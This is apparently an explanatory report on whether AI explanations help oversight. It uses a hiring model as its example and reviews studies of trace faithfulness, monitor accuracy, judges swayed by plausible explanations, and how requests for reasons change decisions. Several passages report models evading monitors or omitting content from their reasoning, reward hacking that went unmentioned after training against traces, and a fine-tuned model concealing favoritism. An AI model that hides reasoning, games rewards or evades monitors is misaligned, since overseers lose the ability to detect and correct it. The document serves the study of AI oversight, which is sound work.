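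Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. A weaker model gained about 30 percentage points from explanations and a stronger one gained 15, both far more than people did. The predictions were yes-or-no, yet the models agreed with people only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. Tests with automated predictors, including the test of 18 models, may therefore overstate how much explanations would help a human overseer.

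The volunteers' notes suggest that people did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned programs that provide school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to predict the model's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Other volunteers relied on a plausible detail that turned out not to matter. One inferred from an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. This supports asking the hiring company to quote the rule behind a decision and its exceptions, rather than provide a sympathetic paragraph about the candidate's strengths, because a recruiter can apply a rule to the next applicant.

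### Detecting a bad influence

Accuracy is a poor measure of detection when the thing to detect is rare. If age decided 5 of 100 rejections, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 95% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues instead use a measure called g-mean squared, which they take from work by Guan and colleagues (2025). It draws on two rates. The true positive rate is the share of affected decisions that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of unaffected decisions that it leaves alone. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so squaring it gives the product itself:

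g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a monitor flags 4 of the 5 rejections decided by age and leaves alone 76 of the other 95. Both rates are 0.8, so its score, the product of the two, is 0.64. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores 0. Flipping a coin would score about 0.25, so 0.3 is poor.

The measure doesn't show how much work the alarms create. The monitor in this example raises 23 alarms, 19 of them false. A recruiter who investigates all 23 might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

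Experiments with planted influences need a further adjustment, because a model that follows a hint might have given the same answer without it. Suppose a manager's favorable remark raises the number of times the model selects a candidate from 30 in 100 to 50 in 100. The remark probably caused about 20 of the 50 selections, but nobody can tell which 20. If all 50 were counted as influenced, a monitor that correctly flagged only those 20 would have a true positive rate of just 20 out of 50. Lewis-Lim and colleagues adjust the true positive rate to correct for this. They also measure the true negative rate with and without the planted influence.

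Using both measures, they found that simulatability and monitorability can change independently. They used several methods to train the three small models to write shorter traces. NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but monitors could usually still tell when a user's opinion or a misleading remark had swayed the answer. One sentence may be enough to disclose an influence, so the disclosure can remain even in a much shorter trace.

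NSG fell mainly because the models became less consistent. Olmo3-7B, for example, had originally predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and almost nobody else. In its traces, glucose was the deciding factor, and NSG on that dataset was 76.7%. After one kind of training, glucose was still the main risk factor in its traces, but its answers varied much more from run to run, and NSG fell to 11.8%. An overseer who saw only the second figure might conclude that the explanations had become vaguer, when the main change was in the decisions.

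### A jury that had the answer

A monitor can also fail because it is bad at judging what it reads. In the first of their two case studies, Li and colleagues asked a model to examine code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models then labeled each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors received the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer written in advance.

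The jury chose the right label for only 42% of 59 new cases from DeepSeek-14B, though the task should have been easy. It would have scored 53% by labeling every analysis "correct". Across three models, the jury labeled just 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Under stricter instructions that required quoting evidence from the code, the jurors instead rejected almost every analysis.

In one case, the model's analysis was that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in memory, would cause a program to reserve too little space. This was wrong because the functions that measured the text and the functions that copied it all stopped at the same null character. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it. The reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other too. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.56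 with each other, while the jury scored only about 0.15 with either of them.

Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the traces reflected the model's computation. They found a pattern in DeepSeek-14B's activations that accompanied identifying a vulnerability, and they neutralized it while the model worked. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralized random patterns. This suggests that the stated step played some part in the decision, but the statistical evidence is borderline and covers only one step, so the study isn't quite an example of a faithful trace that was useless. It more firmly supports the conclusion that a monitor's failure isn't evidence of unfaithfulness, because the jurors could have compared the analysis with the reference answer even if the trace had been invented afterwards.

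If a company's monitor misses biased rejections, the company might demand longer explanations from the hiring model when the problem is actually the monitor. To find out which model is at fault, the company can give a human expert the same records. If the expert can spot the bias and the monitor can't, longer explanations probably won't help.

### A monitor that didn't need the trace

In the second case study, the prompt included a hint like those described in the previous section, that an expert, such as a Stanford professor, endorsed a wrong answer. In one history question, the model originally answered correctly that a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimages. It switched to trade routes when told that the professor endorsed that option.

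Li and colleagues gave a monitor 22 cases, half of them with changed answers, and it classified all 22 correctly. But the monitor also had the correct answer to each question. The model gave the hinted wrong answer in every changed case and the right answer in every other case, so flagging every wrong answer would also have scored 22 out of 22, without using the trace.

The monitor's success therefore didn't show that the traces were faithful. About 73% of the traces in this part of the study mentioned the expert, but mentioning a hint doesn't establish how it affected the answer. Seven attempts to find a specific place in the model where the hint took effect all failed. The effect may have been spread across many parts of the model, or the methods may not have been good enough to find it.

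Twenty-two cases is also a small sample. A monitor that was right only 87% of the time would get all 22 correct about once in every 21 attempts. And the method doesn't carry over easily to hiring. There is usually no answer key showing which candidate the model should have chosen, so a monitor can't detect a swayed decision just by checking whether it is wrong.

### Stating what the evidence supports

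The licensing statement, with its separate label for each link in a claim, is meant to stop people from treating one of these results as proof of another. In the worked example that Li and colleagues give, a university uses DeepSeek-14B as a tutor and worries that it defers to false claims of authority. The hint study would support the following statement:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
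| From the model's computation to its trace | 73% of traces mention the authority, but no analysis shows that they reflect how it affected the answer | Tested, unsupported |
| From the trace to the final answer | None | Assumed |
| From the trace and answer to the monitor's verdict | The monitor was correct in 22 of 22 cases | Tested, supported |

The university may use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases. It may provisionally treat the tutor's answers as based on the stated reasoning, until someone tests this by editing traces or cutting them short. It may not present the trace to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

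The hiring company could use the same format. In the first invented case in the previous section, adding the required certificate helped the candidate far more than adding a swimming certificate did. That supports the claim that the required certificate mattered, but not the claim that the company's monitor would catch rejections based on age. To test that, the company would have to collect decisions that age is known to have influenced, mix them with others, and see which ones the monitor flags.

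The format rewards companies for not testing links. A company can list an untested link as assumed and still get a conditional license, but if it tests the link and gets an unclear result, it has to list the link as unsupported and gets no license. Li and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring each assumption to come with a way of testing it, and an overseer could also set a deadline for the test. The format also doesn't specify how much evidence makes a link "supported", so an overseer should check the number of cases as well as the label.

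### When a good explanation lowers the bar

The jury may have accepted bad analyses because its members could not tell them from good ones, or because they were too willing to accept anything plausible. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates these two problems. Fourteen multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, judged answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The picture, question and answer stayed the same, but sometimes the answer came with an explanation. Of the 180 answers in the main test, 96 were wrong.

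The table gives the average share of answers that the judges rejected.

| | No explanation | Plain justification | Reasoning trace | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

With an explanation, the judges caught fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Cai and colleagues analyzed this with signal detection theory, which calculates two quantities from the rejection rates:

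d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. The value d′ measures how well a judge distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones, and c measures how strict the judge is. A judge with a lower c accepts answers more readily.

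Applying the formulas to the averages in the table gives a d′ of 0.54 and a c of −0.46 without an explanation, and a d′ of 0.61 and a c of −0.84 with a plain justification. The judges' ability to discriminate hardly changed, but they became much more lenient. Cai and colleagues calculated the figures for each judge separately and reached the same conclusion. The average shift toward acceptance was statistically significant, but the average change in discrimination was not.

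Overall accuracy alone would not have revealed this. It fell by less than 2 points because the judges also accepted more correct answers, which nearly offset the additional wrong answers they accepted.

Plausible explanations changed even confident judgments. When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible one. It did so only 10% of the time when the explanation was empty filler, so extra text alone doesn't account for the effect. Explanations borrowed from a different question made all 14 judges stricter. The judges were responding to what the explanation said, and a relevant argument for the answer could be enough to change their verdict.

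The researchers tried 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, and on average they worked about as well as a plain justification. The persuasiveness of the wording was unrelated to how many wrong answers got through. An overseer who watches for pushy or emotional language is therefore watching for the wrong sign, because a calm, relevant paragraph is just as likely to make her less careful.

Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, didn't follow the pattern in the main test. Both caught slightly more wrong answers with explanations than without, and Luna also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though it did become too accepting on a separate set of questions. So the effect isn't inevitable, and it was larger in the open-weight models than in most of the commercial ones. The study tested automated judges looking at pictures, so it doesn't show that recruiters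 reading about job applications would behave the same way, though the volunteers who became more confident but not more accurate give some reason to expect it.

Becoming more lenient isn't always bad. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 hiring decisions, 50 of them wrong, and its reviewers behave like the average judge in the table. Without explanations, they would catch about 21 of the wrong decisions and object to 221 of the 950 good ones. With plain justifications, they would catch 15 and object to 120. Some companies would prefer the second result, which misses six more bad decisions but avoids about a hundred unnecessary objections. But they could get much the same result by telling reviewers to object less often. To be worth providing, explanations should help reviewers tell good decisions from bad ones.

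A company can test whether explanations help its reviewers by planting decisions it knows are wrong, each with a plausible explanation, among real ones. Reviewers would record a verdict before and after reading each explanation, and the company should count the wrong decisions they catch separately from the good decisions they question. Recording a verdict first may not stop explanations from swaying reviewers, since Cai and colleagues found that having judges solve the question themselves first gave limited or inconsistent protection, as did telling them to be cautious. But comparing the two verdicts would show which way explanations push reviewers, and how far.

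### Testing the tests

Every measure of faithfulness is hard to check because nobody normally knows a model's true reasons. Researchers have therefore started to test the measures on cases where they do know. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two approaches. In one, experts label reasoning traces as faithful or unfaithful, and researchers check whether a measure agrees with the labels. In the other, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues used in 2026, researchers construct tasks in which the model's output shows which intermediate steps the model must have carried out.

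Suppose someone asks a model to multiply 19 by 21 and it answers 400. The correct answer is 399, but rounding both numbers to 20 gives 400. If the trace describes an exact multiplication, it is almost certainly unfaithful, and a good measure should give it a low score.

The second approach doesn't rely on experts, who have to judge a trace without seeing the computation behind it. But both approaches are limited because the known answers belong to particular tasks. A measure that works on arithmetic may fail on job applications, where the output reveals less about how the model reached it. According to the thesis, training a model to do better on one measure also may not improve its scores on others. This is a reason to ask a developer who reports a single faithfulness score which measure it used and on what kind of task.

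The hiring company could run a rough test by instructing a copy of the model to reject everyone from a certain postcode without mentioning the rule, then seeing whether the company's usual checks catch the false explanations. If the checks miss them, the company has no reason to trust those checks on the real model. Catching them would be only modest evidence that the checks work on the real model, because a rule in the instructions may be easier to detect than a bias acquired in training.

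### Monitoring newer models

A monitor that works on today's model may fail on the next one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, has been tracking the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

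According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on an institute's findings, newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their working. In tests, they were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long traces. The institute gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. In simulated tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at evading monitors that checked only their actions.

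OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models can reason without writing out a chain of thought and how well they can control what a chain of thought contains. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

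凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability to include evidence from a system's actions and outputs as well as its reasoning.

The hiring model's task of comparing two applications takes little reasoning, so a capable model can probably do it without writing anything down. A trace that doesn't mention age is therefore weak evidence that age played no part. Editing the applications and checking whether the decision changes still works, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. The company should also repeat the monitor test every time it changes models, even if the old monitor had a perfect score.

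## Measuring whether a demand for reasons changes the decision

The counterfactual tests and the monitor tests treat the hiring model's decision as fixed and measure how well its explanation fits. But a request for reasons goes into the prompt along with the two applications, so it can affect which candidate the model picks. Suppose the company lets the model choose without explaining, and runs it again with a request for reasons whenever someone appeals. The model might pick the other candidate the second time. Even if it picks the same one, its reasons come from a different procedure from the one that rejected the applicant.

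Having to give reasons changes people's decisions too, and psychologists have spent decades studying when it improves them.

### When expecting to justify a decision helps people

Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself "accountability", although it is closer to what philosophers call answerability. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research on when it weakens people's biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. Aleksovska et al. (2019) later counted 266 experiments. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps when people learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know.

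An earlier experiment shows why these conditions matter. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised some participants complete confidentiality. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of this second group believed the other person was consistently liberal, some believed the person was consistently conservative, and some knew nothing about the person's politics. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before stating their opinions and some afterwards, but everyone knew from the start whether they would have to justify their opinions.

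The researchers rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric would score 1. Someone who thought that the worst crimes deserved it, but worried about executing an innocent person, would score 3. Opinions also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
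|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People thought in the most complex way when they didn't know their audience's views and wrote down their thoughts before committing to an opinion. They seem to have anticipated objections from several directions. People who knew the audience's views shifted their own opinions toward those views. When people had already committed to an opinion, expecting to justify it made their thoughts simpler, because they concentrated on why they were right instead of criticizing their own views. Tetlock and his co-authors call this defensive bolstering.

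Surprisingly, people who stated their opinions first didn't shift significantly toward a liberal or conservative audience, although they knew whom they would be talking to. The shift seems to have required time to think about the issue with that audience in mind. Among people who didn't expect to justify anything, whether they stated their opinions first made almost no difference to the complexity of their thoughts.

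Complex thoughts aren't necessarily correct, and the death penalty debate has no agreed answer to check them against. The 1989 paper cites experiments in which expecting to justify a judgment made people less overconfident and less attached to their first impressions. But it also cites one in which decision-makers with insecure jobs put the most resources into a failing policy when they had to answer to a skeptical board. *Do the Right Thing* reports a related problem among professionals. In a simulated meeting, accountability sometimes led staff from several advertising agencies to emphasize what their colleagues and clients would accept over the most accurate information.

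For the hiring company, this suggests asking recruiters for reasons before they sign a rejection. A recruiter who has to defend a rejection she has already signed will probably just produce more arguments for it.

### Judging people by their reasoning or by their results

An organization can judge people by how they reached a decision (process accountability) or by how it turned out (outcome accountability). Many researchers have preferred process accountability, arguing that pressure to get results makes people anxious and defensive without giving them guidance on what to do.

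The evidence is mixed. *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020) describes an eye-tracking study in which managers judged on process made better funding decisions than managers judged on outcomes. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports the same advantage in simple tasks but not in more complex ones, where the meaning of one piece of information depends on the others. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) state their finding in their title: *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use*.

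The longest test comes from a ten-month forecasting tournament. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 people to process accountability, outcome accountability or a mixture of the two. They all had the same training and gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile test. The researchers judged the process group on the quality of their explanations and on habits associated with good forecasting, such as updating often, and the outcome group only on accuracy.

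They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. The process group's averaged forecasts scored 0.330, the mixed group's 0.297 and the outcome group's 0.277. However, the process group's written explanations did more to improve readers' forecasts.

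In the study, judging people by their reasons produced more useful reasons and somewhat worse forecasts. The study is weaker evidence on whether judging reasons is better than no accountability. A group with no accountability did much worse, at 0.411, but its members had no training and the researchers had not randomly assigned them from the same pool as the main groups.

A hiring company can't easily copy the outcome condition, because it takes months to find out whether a new employee is any good, and nobody finds out how the people it rejected would have done. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* also describes a trade-off between judging the process, which gives managers more control, and judging outcomes, which encourages more innovation. Most companies would probably choose control for rejections.

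### The three-condition experiment

None of this tells an overseer how a language model will react. To find out, she can give the model the same pairs of applications under three instructions:

1. **Direct choice.** Reply with only the name of the better candidate.
2. **Reason after.** Name the better candidate, then explain the choice in one sentence.
3. **Reason before.** Explain in one sentence which candidate is better and why, then give the name.

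Everything else should stay the same, including the model version, the order of the applications and the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer puts before every conversation). Each pair needs its own session, as in a counterfactual test.

A reason that comes after the choice can't have influenced it. If the model still chooses differently than it does in the direct condition, either the instruction to explain affected the choice or the difference is ordinary variation.

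Ordinary variation can be surprisingly large. If a model picks candidate A with probability p, two independent runs of the same prompt agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². With p = 0.8, that is 0.68, so two runs will disagree 32% of the time although nothing has changed. An overseer who runs each condition once could easily mistake this for an effect of the explanation. She should run each condition many times and run the direct condition twice, as in these invented results for one pair of applications:

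| Condition | Times A chosen, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Direct choice, first batch | 80 |
| Direct choice, second batch | 77 |
| Reason after | 79 |
| Reason before | 55 |

The top three figures differ by about as much as we would expect from chance. Asking for the reason first lowers A's chances by about 25 points, with a margin of error of about 13.

A fourth condition would help explain the drop. The overseer could ask the model to summarize the job advertisement in one sentence before choosing. If that lowers A's chances just as much, the cause is writing something first, and the reasons may not matter.

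The experiment is harder to interpret with a reasoning model, because the model produces a reasoning trace before even its "direct" choice. The comparison therefore measures only what the visible explanation adds.

### Short and long explanations of risky choices

Choices between gambles suit this kind of experiment because arithmetic gives one possible standard for a good choice. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (February 2026), Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik tested 20 models on three pairs of gambles. In one pair, the model chose between an 80% chance of $5,000 and a certain $3,500. The gamble is worth 0.8 × $5,000 = $4,000 on average, so someone who cares only about the average payoff would take it. In another version, both amounts were losses, and the same person would choose the certain loss of $3,500. The researchers gave the models either the odds or only a list of past payoffs.

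The researchers prompted each model to give only the letter of the chosen option, the letter with "one brief sentence for explanation", or the letter with a brief mathematical explanation. They asked each model 324 questions, counting different orders and framings, and repeated each question ten times. They then measured how closely each model's pattern of choices matched that of a hypothetical agent that always maximizes the average payoff.

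The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made choices that closely matched the imaginary agent's, with correlations of 0.86 or more. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had correlations below 0.5, and their choices also depended more on the order of the options and on whether the prompt described gains or losses. Comparisons between related open-weight models suggest that the main difference is training in mathematical reasoning.

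Asking for a short explanation brought most of the conversational models closer to the imaginary agent. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training may respond to such a request with more words but no better reasoning. Both kinds of explanation, however, moved Claude Haiku 4.5 further away from the agent.

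More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed, perhaps because they had already reasoned before answering. But Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models, and two open-weight reasoning models changed considerably when asked for mathematics, though not when asked for a sentence. An overseer therefore can't assume that the request will have no effect on a reasoning model.

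One weakness of the study as a version of the three-condition experiment is that it did not separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Their prompt allowed either order, so it isn't clear whether the short explanations helped because the models used them to work something out.

The other weakness is that ten runs is a small sample for a single question. One of the study's measures of consistency is the gap between the highest and lowest of a model's three choice rates. If a model chose at random between two equally likely options, that gap would average about 27 percentage points even if explanations had no effect. The models were mostly much more decisive than that, and the researchers say that increasing the runs to 50 made little difference to the overall results. But a hiring company that wants to know about one rejection needs more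 than ten runs.

### Reasons before and after a choice

Cai, Hu and colleagues did separate the two orders in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (July 2026), which tested whether language models could stand in for residents in surveys about affordable housing. They asked models to answer as, for example, a Republican who rents or a Democrat with a mortgage. The questions covered the person's support for a new development, and how they would vote on it, if it were two miles or an eighth of a mile from home.

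For three open-weight models, the researchers prepared 90 sets of prompts and ran each set three ways: choice only, choice followed by a brief explanation, and explanation followed by choice. With four answers per set, this gave 360 comparisons between the choice-only answers and the answers from each of the two explanation orders. Answers were on a four-point scale, with higher numbers more supportive.

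| Model | Agreement with direct choices, reason after | Agreement with direct choices, reason before | Average shift, reason before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% | −0.161 |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% | −0.011 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | −0.356 |

Asking Qwen and Gemma for a reason after they answered left nearly all their answers unchanged, but asking for it first changed a fifth of Qwen's answers and more than a third of Gemma's, mostly toward less support for the housing.

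Phi's results are harder to interpret. About a fifth of its answers differed from the direct choices even when the reason came afterwards. The study ran each format only once, so it can't show how much of this was ordinary variation. Ordinary variation probably doesn't explain all of it, because in the main part of the study Phi gave the same answer every time for at least half the combinations of question and type of resident. The instruction to explain, or something else about the format, may have affected its choices. The order of answer and reason accounts for a difference of only about nine points.

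Phi's results also show why an overseer shouldn't look only at averages. When it gave reasons first, 15.3% of its answers became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive, so the average hardly moved although nearly a third of the answers changed. If a hiring model did this, the company's overall hiring statistics would look the same while many applicants got a different result.

The reasons changed with the order too. When the reasons came first, Qwen and Phi mentioned distance over 30 percentage points more often. Qwen also mentioned neighborhoods more and affordability less. Cai, Hu and colleagues warn that their experiment doesn't show that thinking about distance turned the models against the housing, since the mentions of distance might accompany the change in decisions without causing it.

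Given these results, the hiring company faces a trade-off. Asking for the reason after the choice mostly keeps the decision the model would have made anyway, but the reason is then an after-the-fact explanation. If the company asks for the reason first, the reason has a chance to influence the choice, but the model may become a noticeably different decision-maker. The company can reasonably choose either order, provided that it uses the same one for every applicant and tests the version it uses.

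### How prompts and fine-tuning change the reasons

Changing a model's instructions or training it further on a small set of examples (fine-tuning) can also change its reasons. *Follow the Norm*, from August 2026, studied both in three open-weight models: LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of each, one on everyday rules about fairness and cheating and the other on rules that another model had rewritten to be self-interested. They gave all the versions 100 dilemmas in which the model had to choose an action and explain it. In one, an assistant discovers a secret that the user is keeping from a partner. In another, an administrator finds that favoritism decided an appointment. Some runs had no special system prompt, some had one that encouraged following norms such as honesty and fairness, and some had one that encouraged breaking them.

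Two people classified a sample of the reasons without knowing which version had produced them. In LLaMA's case:

| Version and system prompt | Main kind of reason |
|---|---|
| Original, no special prompt | 40% safety rules, 40% moral principles |
| Trained on self-interested rules, no special prompt | 85% self-interest |
| Original, norm-breaking prompt | 85% self-interest |
| Trained on self-interested rules, norm-following prompt | 100% moral principles |

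A paragraph of instructions was thus enough to replace the reasons that fine-tuning had produced, or to make the original model sound like the fine-tuned one. The percentages are imprecise because each combination had only 20 responses, so 85% means 17 of 20. The results were also weaker for the other models. After the same fine-tuning, about 65% of Pixtral's reasons were self-interested, though many of its responses were incoherent, while about 70% of Qwen's still appealed to moral principles.

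The choices changed along with the reasons. In one dilemma about nepotism, the original LLaMA revealed that executives had intervened, citing transparency. The version trained on self-interested rules said that an investigation had found no issues, citing confidentiality and the company's reputation. It also used the language of "boundaries" to justify withholding information, so its respectable vocabulary did not show what it was doing.

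The study describes no condition in which the models chose without giving reasons, so it isn't evidence that asking for reasons changes decisions. It does show that an overseer needs to see the system prompt. If the hiring company's prompt tells the model to value fairness, explanations that emphasize fairness may reflect little more than that instruction. If the company also edits the prompt between the direct condition and the reason-before condition, it can't attribute any difference to the request for reasons.

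### A changed decision or a better one

To tell whether a changed decision is an improvement, the overseer needs a standard that doesn't come from the model's reasons, and she should fix it before seeing the results. She also needs to know the direction of each change. Suppose the company collects 200 past comparisons in which experienced recruiters agreed on the better candidate, and records the model's most frequent choice under two conditions. These figures are invented:

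| | Reason before: right | Reason before: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct choice: right** | 130 | 20 |
| **Direct choice: wrong** | 26 | 24 |

Asking for reasons changed 46 decisions, or 23%, about as many as in the housing study. It corrected 26 mistakes and introduced 20, so accuracy rose only from 75% to 78%. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven nearly half the time. The company could truthfully report that asking for reasons had a large effect on decisions, but it could not claim an improvement from these results.

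The recruiters should judge the applications without seeing the model's explanations, which could make them more lenient. Their agreement is still an imperfect standard, since they may share a prejudice. It also helps to submit pairs of applications that are identical except for age. The model should treat both applications in a pair alike, and this is clear without knowing who the best candidate is. The company can then check whether asking for reasons makes any difference in treatment larger or smaller.

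Even a precise standard may be the wrong one. The imaginary agent that Ge and colleagues use as a standard always prefers an 80% chance of $5,000 to a certain $3,500, but a person who needs $3,500 for rent would be sensible to take the certain money. In another of their pairs, a 33% chance of $100 is worth $33.00 on average and a 34% chance of $96 is worth $32.64, so a model that picks the second option departs from the standard but gives up an average of 36 cents.

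People may disagree about which answer to a moral dilemma is the good one. *Follow the Norm* treats keeping the secret as the safe choice when it describes the dilemmas, but treats concealment by the self-interested version as a failure when it discusses the results. Either view is defensible in some of the cases, but an overseer who hasn't decided which one she holds can't say whether a model that starts revealing secrets has improved.

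The housing answers have a different problem: if Gemma becomes less supportive of a development while speaking for an imaginary homeowner, there is no real homeowner to ask. The researchers could compare the models with 843 real respondents as a group. That is reasonable for a survey, but it doesn't show whether any single answer was right.

### Telling the model that someone will judge its reasons

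Asking for reasons is different from saying that someone will judge those reasons. In the 1989 experiment, all the participants wrote down their thoughts, but only some expected to defend their opinions, and that expectation made a large difference.

The three model studies asked models for reasons, but none describes telling a model that a person or another system would evaluate those reasons, so their results can't show what such an announcement would do. Zhang and colleagues found that commercial models stopped calling any factor important once the prompt spelled out the scoring. This shows that an announcement can change what a model reports, but not that it changes what the model decides.

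An overseer could test that by adding a sentence to the reason-before condition. In one version, the overseer would tell the model only that an auditor will assess its explanation. In others, the sentence would add that the auditor thinks the company hires too many people without certificates, or too few. If the model shifts its choices toward the auditor's stated opinion, it is doing what people did with a liberal or conservative audience. If an auditor with unknown views leads the model to consider more objections, the overseer would still have to check whether its decisions improved.

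The human results are not a reliable guide to how a model will respond. People who expected to justify themselves felt more nervous and embarrassed than those who didn't, but a model could adapt to its audience without feeling either. It could do so because it learned from text in which people do, or because its training rewarded answers that evaluators liked. It could also use the announcement as a clue, since the words "age-discrimination auditor" indicate that age is a sensitive matter in this case, which the model might not otherwise have taken into account.

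For that reason, the company should also run the test without mentioning an auditor, using the exact prompt it uses for real applicants. If older candidates do better only when the prompt mentions an auditor, the company needs to investigate its ordinary decisions.

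## Deciding whether training should reward or penalize stated reasons

Mentioning an auditor in the prompt affects only that session, while training affects all later ones. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers have to decide whether the reward should depend only on what the model does, or also on the reasons it gives.

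Suppose the hiring model rejects a candidate and its reasoning trace includes the remark "graduated in 1988, probably too old for this team". If the developer gives a low score to every trace with a remark like that, the model could get better scores either by no longer counting age against people or by still doing so and leaving out the remark. Both avoid the penalty, and leaving out the remark may take a much smaller change to the model.

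Answerability and accountability conflict here. Asking for reasons is most useful when the answer is candid, but sanctions discourage candor, just as an employee who expects to be fired for admitting a mistake has an incentive to keep quiet. A training penalty isn't accountability in Shoemaker's full sense, since it doesn't require the model to take up the rejected candidate's point of view. It only makes some outputs rarer, possibly including the candid answer.

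Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training a model directly against a monitor of its reasoning can make bad behavior harder to see without eliminating it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason to look for other kinds of training.

Google DeepMind has since published results from a small training run, not part of any production model, that exposed the model's thoughts to the reward process. The results appear in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task) rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its text. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that did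 not expose the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Admitted hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80, so an overseer who counted only those would have reported an improvement of about 10% while the total rose by about a quarter.

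### Leaving traces out of the reward

The simplest solution is to score the final answer and ignore the trace, as OpenAI does for its most advanced reasoning models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes the trace as a private space where the model can think anything without punishment.

Developers have found the policy hard to follow. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic has trained on its models' traces by accident more than once. The post adds that Anthropic doesn't rely much on traces when it argues that its models are safe, so protecting them wasn't a top priority. OpenAI, which the post praises for seemingly avoiding the same mistake, has also reported accidents, affecting models that include GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI's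 analysis showed no clear loss of monitorability, although it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concludes that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accidents would otherwise have caused.

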